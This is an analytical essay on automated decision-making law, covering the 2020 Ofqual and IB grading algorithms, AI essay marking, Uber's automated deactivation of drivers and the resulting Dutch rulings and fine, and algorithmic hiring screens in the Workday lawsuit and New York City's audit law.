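In an ordinary year, a pupil who doubts her grade can have a second examiner review her exam paper. In 2020 there were no papers to review. Pupils could not appeal against their teacher's grade or their rank. Only the school could appeal against the calculated grade, and only on limited grounds, chiefly that someone had used the wrong data or made an administrative mistake, or that past pupils were a poor guide to the 2020 pupils. The last ground might have helped a pupil if she had persuaded her school to use it before her university filled its places. She could also take an exam in the autumn, which would test her own work, but too late for that year's admissions.

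Schools had little chance to object in advance. Ofqual (2020) told head teachers in a letter that it would publish the model's precise details only on results day, because some schools might otherwise work out their results early. This was a fair concern, but if schools could work out their results from the model, the exam boards had little left to decide about individual pupils by then.

Results came out on 13 August, two days after the education secretary had promised that schools could also appeal on the basis of mock exams. Ofqual published the criteria for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. By then, pupils were protesting in the streets. On 17 August Ofqual stopped relying on the calculated grades alone, and pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. Under the calculation,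 27.6% of A-level grades had been at A or above. Under the new rule, that share could not be lower than the 37.7% that teachers had given.

So the grade inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent happened anyway. Teachers now effectively decided the grades, and they did at least know the pupils. Pupils with cautious teachers now lost out, and they still could not challenge their teacher's judgement.

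### Many participants and nobody to judge the pupil

The ICO reported in August 2020 that Ofqual had assured it the grades were not solely automated decisions under Article 22, because teachers and exam board staff took part in deciding them. This argument has some merit. Teachers compared all their pupils to rank them, which took far more judgement than clicking on a finished recommendation. The ranking also affected grades, since a pupil who moved from fourth to third in our class would have gone from a C to a B.

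Foxglove, a legal campaign group, backed a pupil who threatened to sue over the grades, partly on data protection grounds. The best argument on that side is that teachers judged pupils before the calculation and had no power over its result. The European guidelines on Article 22 call for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and in the larger classes there was no such person. Exam board staff could correct an error in the data, but they had none of the pupil's work and could not award her an A* on merit. Ofqual could change the formula, but only for all pupils at once. The grades were withdrawn before a court could rule on the point.

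The second argument seems stronger to me for large classes, where the formula fixed how many students got each grade. In the smallest classes, students received the grades their teachers gave them, so Ofqual was right that people had decided those grades.

Ofqual compared its method to the moderation of coursework, in which exam boards adjust marks given by teachers who are too generous or too strict. Moderators read some of the work before adjusting marks, but in 2020 the boards adjusted teachers' grades without seeing any of the students' work.

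Like the Arkansas nurses, the teachers had the ability to judge but not the authority. The tracing condition was better satisfied, since Ofqual knew how its model worked and defended it in public, and its chief regulator resigned later that month. But the grades still did not respond to what an individual pupil could do.

### Norway and the International Baccalaureate

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which offers a diploma through schools around the world, also cancelled its exams in 2020 and based grades on coursework, teachers' predictions and data about each school. The Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research (2020) told the IB that many graduates and parents had written to the ministry in distress about the results, and asked how the 2020 grading differed from the usual method.

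Norway's data protection authority went further and proposed, in a draft decision, to order the IB to redo the grades. It also objected to the use of "school context" and "historical data". *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, by O'Hare and Amparbeng, dates the draft to 8 August. According to the University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR*, Tobias Judin, a senior official at the authority, complained that the IB had grouped students by their school's past results although all students are different.

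The authority relied on the GDPR's requirements that organisations process personal data fairly and keep it accurate. These apply whether or not a person took part in the decision, so the authority did not need to show that the decision was "solely" automated, and the IB could not have answered by pointing to its teachers and examiners. However, nobody knew what an accurate grade would have been, and a teacher's prediction is also a guess about an exam that never took place. The authority could fairly object that a grade is supposed to describe one student, while part of the evidence described others.

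The IB had until 21 August to respond. By 17 August it had reviewed the results and adjusted some, promising that no student's grade would fall (Information Rights and Wrongs, *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate*, 2020). Like Ofqual, it found raising grades easier than defending each one. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) describes these steps as answering the concerns at least in part.

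### Software that marks essays

Exams have since returned, and the debate has moved to software that marks pupils' written work. In September 2023 Ofqual told exam boards that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Its rules require human judgement, and Ofqual (2024) added that bias, errors and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that the legal basis is Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

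The rule still holds in 2026. In January Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for checking marks and training markers, but "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking. In slides for school exams staff, Ofqual (2026) extends the ban to every component of a qualification, including coursework. Ofqual updated its policy in July but kept its regulatory approach, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, quotes the chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, warning that AI can go beyond the rules people set for it, especially in cases they did not anticipate.

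None of this would clearly have stopped the 2020 calculation. Ofqual's 2024 policy distinguishes AI, which is adaptive and autonomous, from statistical models that support human decisions. The 2020 formula was fixed arithmetic and didn't mark any work. The word "sole" could also allow a token human review.

The assessment industry would like more freedom to use AI in marking. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association points out that human examiners get tired and drift from the standard, which is why exam boards already double-mark and moderate. It describes a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks on more than 91% of answers and passed those it had marked with low confidence to people.

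Whether that is good enough depends on the answers that the software marks confidently but wrongly. For example, it might mark 900 of 10,000 answers differently from the benchmark. If it refers 1,500 doubtful answers to examiners and these include 600 of the 900, its marks for the other 300 stand without anyone having read those answers. Human markers might do worse, but the association does not report how often their marks differ from the same benchmark.

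Texas already uses roughly this approach in its state tests. Since the 2023–24 school year, software trained on human-scored answers has scored the written answers. When the state introduced the system, it planned to send about a quarter of the answers to human scorers, including those on which the software had low confidence and a random sample of the others. The random sample can reveal mistakes in scores that the software gave with high confidence.

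For most answers, the software's score is the only one. Families can ask for a person to rescore a test, and they pay $50 unless the score goes up. Unlike the English exam boards in 2020, the scorer has the pupil's own essay to read. But a family will risk $50 only if it suspects a mistake, and a parent who sees only a low score has little reason to suspect one.

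## Dismissal: Uber's automated deactivation of drivers

When Uber, the ride-hailing company, deactivates a driver's account, he finds out the next time he opens the app, but he may not find out why. Whether or not his contract calls him self-employed, deactivation affects him much as a dismissal would, because he can no longer earn anything through the app. The harm can go further in London, where, according to a drivers' union cited by the law firm Ropes & Gray, taxi firms must tell the licensing authority when they dismiss a driver.

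### From a signal to a closed account

Uber's software applied dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives as examples unnecessary detours that inflate the fare and trips that a driver accepts without intending to complete them. The software could temporarily suspend a driver over such a sign. Uber said that before it closed an account permanently, employees of its risk team in Kraków investigated the case. They were instructed to consider facts beyond the software's output, and two of them had to agree.

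The Dutch data protection authority later found that Uber's software also suspended drivers whose customer ratings were too low and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low, without anyone at Uber taking part. Uber disputes the finding about permanent removals.

A driver on the way to an airport might leave the motorway because of an accident, adding four miles to the trip. Software that compares his route with the shortest one can detect the detour, but whether he cheated depends on why he took it. A reviewer can find out why by checking the traffic reports for that evening or phoning the driver.

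Even accurate software produces many such cases if few drivers cheat. Say that 100 out of 10,000 drivers commit fraud, and that the software flags 90 of them along with 1% of the honest drivers:

honest drivers flagged: 1% × 9,900 = 99

More than half of the 189 flagged drivers are then honest. If the software suspends everyone it flags, all 99 lose income until somebody clears them. How many lose their accounts for good depends on the reviewers. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm 30% of the false signals:

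- If the two reviewers judge independently, about 9 honest drivers lose their accounts (99 × 0.3 × 0.3).
- If the second always agrees with the first, about 30 do.
- If both confirm whatever the software flags, all 99 do.

All three cases satisfy Uber's rule that two employees must agree, so a court can learn very little from the rule alone about how well it protects drivers.

### Two rulings in 2021

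Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so drivers from Britain and Portugal sued it there, with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain the data that platforms hold on them. Four of the drivers had lost their accounts over alleged fraud.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court rejected the four drivers' claim that software alone had decided to deactivate them. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court found that the unanimous decision of two employees amounted to "meaningful human intervention". *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the court accepted Uber's description of the review because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven. The court did order Uber to give two of the drivers the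 data behind its decisions, because Uber had never told them what they had supposedly done, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

The same court reached the opposite result in a separate case, which became public in April 2021. It ordered Uber to restore the drivers' accounts within a week because the decisions to close them were solely automated, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But this was a default judgment because Uber had not appeared in court, as Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports, and the company said it would contest the ruling. Neither ruling is good evidence of what the employees in Kraków did, since the court had only Uber's account of the review in the first case and only the drivers' account in the second.

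The court decided a case against Ola, a rival of Uber, on the same day as the March ruling. Ola's software automatically deducted money from drivers when it classed a trip as invalid. The court found that these deductions affected drivers significantly and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria for them. Gellert and colleagues believed that no court in Europe had recognised a right to such an explanation under the GDPR before. They considered the Uber deactivations clear-cut by comparison, since a team had taken the decisions.

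### What Uber could not show on appeal

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not find it so clear-cut. On 4 April 2023 it ruled that Uber had closed three of the four accounts by solely automated decisions, in breach of Article 22. The judges did not say that the risk team was invented. They held that Uber had failed to show that the team's involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act", a passage quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Together with BDK Advokati and WageIndicator's *April 2023*, TaxiPoint gives a fairly full picture of the missing evidence:

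- Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.
- It had not explained how their judgement influenced the decisions about the three drivers.
- Nothing showed that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.
- There were no examples or figures of cases in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before deciding whether to close his account.

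The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The judges found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

Giving a conversation this much weight makes sense because the driver is often the only one who knows about the accident on the motorway. A dishonest driver can also claim there was an accident, so the reviewer still has to check. And a company that knows what courts look for can have somebody read out a script over the phone and then confirm the software's signal as before, so the reviewers' knowledge and their effect on the outcome still matter. Figures on how often the team cleared a suspended driver would probably have helped Uber more than its description of the procedure. In the example of the 189 drivers, a team that never cleared anyone would wrongly dismiss dozens of honest people.

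The drivers had lost in 2021 because they did not challenge Uber's account of its own office, but the appeal court ruled against Uber in 2023 because the company had not supported that account with evidence. The appeal ruling also moved the risk of missing evidence to the party that has the records, as the German court's presumption about credit scores did.

The three successful drivers were also entitled to an explanation. Uber had argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The court accepted that Uber could withhold some information, but not that it could refuse to give any explanation. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), companies had to disclose the factors they considered and, in aggregate form, the weight of each.

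But the court granted this right only for solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation in such a case in 2020. Uber had told the fourth driver, for example, what he was accused of, but because someone had interviewed him, he could not demand to know how the software had flagged him. A company that improves its human review may thus have to tell drivers less about its software.

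In two further judgments on the same day, the court applied Article 22 to less dramatic decisions, including how Uber sets prices and allocates trips and how Ola scores the likelihood that a driver is committing fraud. A single fare hardly matters to a driver, but the court reasoned that the pricing system determines his income because it sets every fare he receives. In a 2026 collective action, the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International makes a similar complaint about pay and the allocation of trips, according to a document on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website. The court has not yet tested those allegations.

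The drivers won their appeal, but Uber did not promptly give them the explanation they were owed. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

### The fine of €824,990,000

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, demanded much more from Uber on 21 August 2026, when it published a fine of €824,990,000. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator on behalf of drivers there. The French regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart. The complaints came from 171 drivers and the conduct took place from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection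 Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The Dutch regulator found two violations: Uber had made solely automated decisions that significantly affected drivers, and it had not told them enough about those decisions. The first finding covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, states that no human intervened in any of these decisions.

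The Court of Appeal had dealt with permanent deactivations for fraud, where Uber could at least name a team of reviewers. The fine mostly concerns decisions for which the regulator found no reviewer. The regulator also treated a temporary suspension as serious enough for Article 22. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and how long an effect lasts is relevant under the European guidelines. But drivers pay for their cars whether or not they can work. If a driver normally takes home €120 a day and pays €300 a week for his car, a four-day suspension costs him €480, more than a week's car payment.

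The European Data Protection Board says Uber has stopped the conduct. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Sterling reports that Uber says it never automated permanent deactivation, and that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings.

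Uber and the regulator contradict each other on permanent deactivation for low ratings, so the court will have to examine what happened to individual accounts. Even if an employee approved each deactivation, Uber might still lose, because Article 22 still applies to a decision that receives only token approval. Uber's current human review may protect drivers, but it is no defense to a complaint about a practice that ended in 2022.

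The figure of 126 helps Uber's case less than it seems to, because it covers only one year and one ground for deactivation and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. ADCU said in an earlier case that it had seen more than 1,000 drivers since 2018 who claimed that a company had wrongly accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. These are one side's unverified claims, but they suggest that low ratings were only part of the problem.

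The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers, more than any of them can have lost. However, European regulators base such fines on a company's size so that a large company will notice them. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and that Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine was therefore a little under half the maximum of about €1.78 billion. This explains how it could be so large, but the court will have to consider whether the violations deserved it.

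None of the money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### A human decision under the Platform Work Directive

In October 2024, the EU adopted a more specific rule for companies that organise people's work through an app or website, such as Uber. Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other equally harmful decision.

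Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the provision has no exception for decisions based on consent or necessary for a contract. It also explicitly covers temporary suspensions, so the software could flag the driver who left the motorway but not suspend him.

The drawback is that, in the example above, the 90 drivers who were cheating would keep overcharging passengers until somebody looked at their cases. A delay matters more if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning. The platform then needs someone on duty who can suspend the driver immediately, which Uber can afford more easily than a start-up with 50 couriers.

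The requirement of "a human being" is easy to meet, and the two employees in Kraków would meet it. Other provisions of the directive are meant to prevent token review. Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems and evaluate the effects of individual decisions. These people must have the competence, training and authority for this work, including the authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing it.

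That protection addresses a problem that training cannot solve. An employee who fears punishment for overriding the software, as the plaintiffs allege happened at UnitedHealth, may understand the case and still confirm the result. But the protection does not stop a manager from discouraging overrides without punishing anyone, by giving each reviewer 80 cases a day. It is also unclear whether Article 10(2), which protects the people who oversee and evaluate the system, covers an employee who only decides on individual accounts. National legislators should settle this.

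Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system took *or supported*. This closes the gap that Metikoš criticised, because the fourth driver could now ask about the software even though someone had interviewed him. The platform must give written reasons for closing an account no later than the day of closure. If the worker requests a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, offer compensation.

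These provisions protect self-employed people as well as employees, which is important for Uber drivers because their status is still in dispute. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat them all as employees, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. The law firm Linklaters explains that the directive separately requires member states to presume that platform workers are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. But drivers can demand a human decision without first establishing that they are employees.

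The directive set 2 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Until a state does so, the directive generally does not bind private companies. If a country is late, a driver there may be able to seek damages from the state but cannot simply enforce Article 10 against Uber. The directive also does not help the British drivers who brought the Amsterdam cases, because the UK has left the EU. They have to rely on the British test of "meaningful human involvement".

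### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, objecting that its notification requirements would cover even harmless tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It covers discipline and dismissal by ordinary employers and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

According to an article in the National Law Review, the law bars employers from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for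 the decision.

The second rule covers cases that fall outside Article 22 because of the word "solely". Its weak point is the choice of evidence. For example, software may give a call-centre worker a low score because her calls last too long. A reviewer who opens the call log will see that the calls are long and may consider the score corroborated. If the reviewer also asks the supervisor, she may learn that he sends this worker all the most difficult complaints. The score is then accurate but misleading, and the employer may not dismiss the worker because of it. The law allows the reviewer to ask the supervisor but does not clearly require it.

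An employer that relied primarily on software must tell the worker so in writing when it informs her of the decision. It must also state that a person reviewed and corroborated the software's output, and give her someone to contact. She can then ask for a description of the data about her that the software used.

The statute does not define "primarily", so employers will be tempted to say that the score was only one factor among several. To counter this, the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that an automated system played a part in a dismissal. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Uber's experience in the Court of Appeal suggests that proving either could be hard without good records. But the worker first has to discover that the employer used software, and an employer that denies primary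 reliance will not send her the notice.

Enforcement is the law's main limitation. The state's labour commissioner can investigate and issue citations, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Public prosecutors can sue for injunctions and punitive damages. Workers cannot sue for lost wages or emotional distress, according to another article in the National Law Review, although they may be able to seek civil penalties on the state's behalf.

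If corroborating a dismissal takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, the review costs the employer $120. An employer that considered only the $500 penalty would save money by skipping the review unless it expected to be caught in at least 24% of cases (120 ÷ 500). The prospect of punitive damages gives employers more reason to do the review, but only if a prosecutor pursues the case. A federal bill with a similar name would let workers sue for up to $20,000 per violation, or $40,000 if the violation was wilful or repeated, but it has little support in Congress.

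SB 947 also exempts workplaces where a union contract clearly waives its requirements and meets certain other conditions, including protection against algorithmic discrimination. A union can at least negotiate for something in return for the waiver. Gig workers are excluded without any such negotiation, so an Uber driver in Los Angeles who loses his account over low ratings has no right under this law to have a person check the ratings.

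## Hiring: screening applicants whom no person sees

In hiring, software may do the most harm to people whose applications nobody opened. By contrast, a reviewer who wrongly confirms a worker's dismissal was at least given the case to review.

Large employers receive more applications than their staff can read. Workday, a Californian company that sells personnel software, says it processed almost one million job applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Not all its customers use AI to process applications. Those that do can have the software grade or rank applicants, and a busy recruiter will naturally start with those placed highest.

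### A thousand applicants and fifty files

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and invites ten people to an interview. She has full authority over those 50, so she can reject the applicant ranked first and interview the one ranked 48th. But she can't choose anyone from the other 950, because she doesn't know who they are.

Say that 100 of the 1,000 could do the job well, and that the software puts 30 of them in the top 50:

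good applicants among those she reads: 30 of 50 (60%)

good applicants among those she doesn't read: 70 of 950 (about 7%)

If she had picked 50 applications at random, about five would have been good, so the software looks excellent to her even though it has hidden 70 of the 100 good applicants. She will notice the 20 weak applicants in her pile and can override the software by rejecting them, but nothing in her work will draw her attention to the good applicants it hid.

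More time, better training and greater authority would help her judge the 50 files, but would do nothing for the 950 unless she also opened some of them. Nor can she correct a bias in the ranking by being fair herself. Suppose that only five of the top 50 are aged 40 or over, and that she interviews one in five of the people she reads about, whatever their age:

| | Aged 40 or over | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
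| Applied | 400 | 600 |
| Read by the recruiter | 5 | 45 |
| Interviewed | 1 | 9 |
| Interviewed, as a share of those read | 20% | 20% |
| Interviewed, as a share of all who applied | 0.25% | 1.5% |

A younger applicant was six times as likely as an older one to get an interview, but an investigator who checked only the recruiter's decisions would find that she treated the two groups alike.

The cut-off may also be one that nobody chose. A credit committee that requires 500 points has set a threshold and can be asked to defend it, whereas the recruiter may stop reading after 50 applications because she has found enough people to interview. The application in 51st place might have been read if one fewer person had applied. A refusal is therefore harder to explain than one based on a credit score, because it depends on 999 other people as well as on the applicant's own file.

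One remedy is for the recruiter to read a few applications chosen at random from below the cut-off. Ten of them would contain fewer than one good applicant on average, so she would learn little from a single vacancy. Over 100 similar vacancies, she would read 1,000 such applications and find about 74 good applicants. The employer could then see whom the software tends to miss, though the recruiter would have a fifth more to read.

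### Derek Mobley's applications

The most important lawsuit about such software is against Workday, not the employers that use it. Rita Lin (2024), the federal judge in San Francisco who is hearing the case, set out the allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree who suffers from anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and none hired him. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there on contract. He applied for another job, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

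Mobley sued in 2023. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. He alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and so disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability.

The plaintiff's first obstacle was that Workday itself had not refused to hire him. According to the law firm Proskauer, Judge Lin dismissed his original complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, and he then argued that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws count an employer's agents as employers. In July 2024 Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent if its customers had delegated to its software the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants.

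Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then rejects everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet, unlike what is alleged of Workday's software, plays no part in deciding whom to hire. It made no difference to Lin whether software or a person reading CVs in an office did the screening.

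At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool wouldn't know this, so they wouldn't be discriminating intentionally. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. This is the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, and the agency theory closes it by making the party that understands the tool liable.

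In the same ruling, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it screens applicants but does not find them for employers. The ruling did not test Mobley's factual allegations, which Lin had to assume were true at that stage.

### Who was denied a recommendation?

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action on age discrimination. Her order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". The standard for this preliminary step is low, and the only result is that people receive a notice and can choose to join.

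Workday replied that it does not recommend anyone, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. But one of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports to the employer that the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that software can take part in a decision without being able to reject anyone automatically. A person belongs to the collective if all of the following are true:

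- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

This definition covers the applicant in 700th place, whom our recruiter never rejected in the ordinary sense. It may also cover an applicant rated a "fair" match even if the recruiter ignored the rating and read the whole application carefully. Lin answered that the alleged harm is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants need not show that they would otherwise have got the job. That harm is enough for a court to order an end to the practice, but an applicant who wants damages may have to prove more about her own case. Lin left the parties to work out which scores count as a recommendation.

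Workday warned that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin did not consider the collective's potential size a reason to withhold notice. According to PPC Land, she later ruled that the collective also covered the features of HiredScore, another Workday product. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026.

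Two rulings in 2026 allowed most of the case to continue. In March, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants against disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, as HR Dive (2026) notes, so Workday may do better on appeal. In June, Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

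She also let stand a claim that the software relies on "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. One plaintiff is a cancer survivor. If the software marks applicants down for a year without work, it may be marking her down for her treatment, much as a credit model that uses postcodes marks people down for their neighbours' defaults.

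### Does the employer decide?

Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools assess only qualifications, that it tests them for bias, and that they do not make hiring decisions. A spokesperson told ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

Workday developed this defence in two court filings on 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the plaintiffs' request to sue over race, sex, age and disability discrimination on behalf of classes of applicants that could include millions of people. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective. Workday argues that each employer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and that the employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that applicants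 reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison does little to show whether there was discrimination. Most applicants for a popular job hear nothing or get a rejection, however the employer chooses. In the example above, 990 out of 1,000 would miss out on an interview even if the recruiter read every file. A useful comparison would test whether older applicants did worse than younger ones where a feature was on, and whether the gap was smaller where it was off. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. That is a serious weakness in the lawsuit, which 15,000 people have joined.

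The plaintiffs do have statistics on race and sex. They say that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and rejections of women by more than 15, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. If the calculations are right, chance is not a plausible explanation. But a standard deviation doesn't tell us how large the disadvantage was. Suppose that a share *p* of a group of *n* applicants should have moved forward. A shortfall of 18 standard deviations is then:

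gap = 18 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If *p* is 20%, the gap is 7.2 percentage points for 10,000 applicants, which would mean that the group lost more than a third of its chances. For a million applicants, the gap is only 0.72 points, a loss of less than a twentieth. Either gap could be unlawful, but they would be very different findings about the software.

The plaintiffs also point to rejections that arrived quickly, often at night or on weekends. This timing suggests that no person read those applications, but it doesn't show that AI rejected them. A simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a work permit, could also produce quick rejections. Lin's order excludes people who were screened only by criteria the employer chose.

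Workday's defence would be strong for an employer whose staff opened every application, and much weaker for one whose recruiters never went beyond the first page of results. Records of which applications recruiters opened, if employers kept them, would be better evidence of human control than any statement about who had the final say. An employer can also switch the feature off. On the Delft account, that could amount to meaningful control if someone at the employer understood what the ranking misses, but an employer that reads only the top of the list has little chance of finding out.

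Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few people will pay for a federal lawsuit over a job they might not have got anyway.

### New York City's audits

Lawsuits over hiring software are rare, perhaps because many applicants don't know that employers use it, according to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. New York City tried to fix this with Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. Before using an "automated employment decision tool", an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The law does not require a person to review any application, and it does not forbid tools that do badly in the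 audit.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer can therefore say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and conclude that the law doesn't apply.

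That may be true for the 50 applicants whose files our recruiter reads, but the ranking was the only factor for the other 950, so the tool arguably falls within the rules. But the employer decides for itself whether the rules apply, and a candidate who sees no notice cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law.

In a 2024 study of the law by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because the discretion the law allows made it impossible to tell how many of the other employers had violated it.

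The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city had done little to check compliance. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and most of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's helpline did not reach the department. It had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they hardly deter an employer that nobody investigates.

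Even an employer that complies may learn little about its ranking. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not detect the age discrimination that Mobley alleges. For tools that give scores, auditors compare how often each group scores above the median. If 500 women and 500 men apply and 250 of each score above the median, the audit will show no disparity. But if recruiters read only the top 50 applications, and 10 are from women and 40 from men, a man is four times as likely as a woman to have his application read. An audit of a ranked list should test the part that recruiters read.

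### Britain and Connecticut

According to the ICO's recruitment review of March 2026, many employers were probably automating decisions without realising it. A UK employer like our recruiter's could easily be one of them. The recruiter took a meaningful part in the decisions about 50 people, but if she rejected the other 950 with one click, it is hard to see any meaningful human involvement in those decisions.

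An employer that thinks a person made the decisions will presumably not offer those 950 applicants the safeguards that British law now requires for automated decisions, such as human intervention. If it did, and only 5% of them asked for a review, the recruiter would have 48 more files to read, nearly as many as she read at first. She would also have to compare these applicants with people she may already have interviewed, so a review is much more useful before the employer fills the job.

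An earlier ICO examination of companies that supply such tools, reported in November 2024, found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity from their names. An employer would struggle to detect this by reading the applications at the top of the list, which is a good reason to inspect suppliers as well as recruiters.

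Connecticut adopted disclosure rules for automated employment decisions in 2026, and since 1 October its law SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. Connecticut employers therefore remain liable when they use a vendor's tool, and under Lin's ruling on agents the vendor may be liable too, even though the employer formally decides. Neither can send a rejected applicant to the other, the way German banks and SCHUFA did for years.

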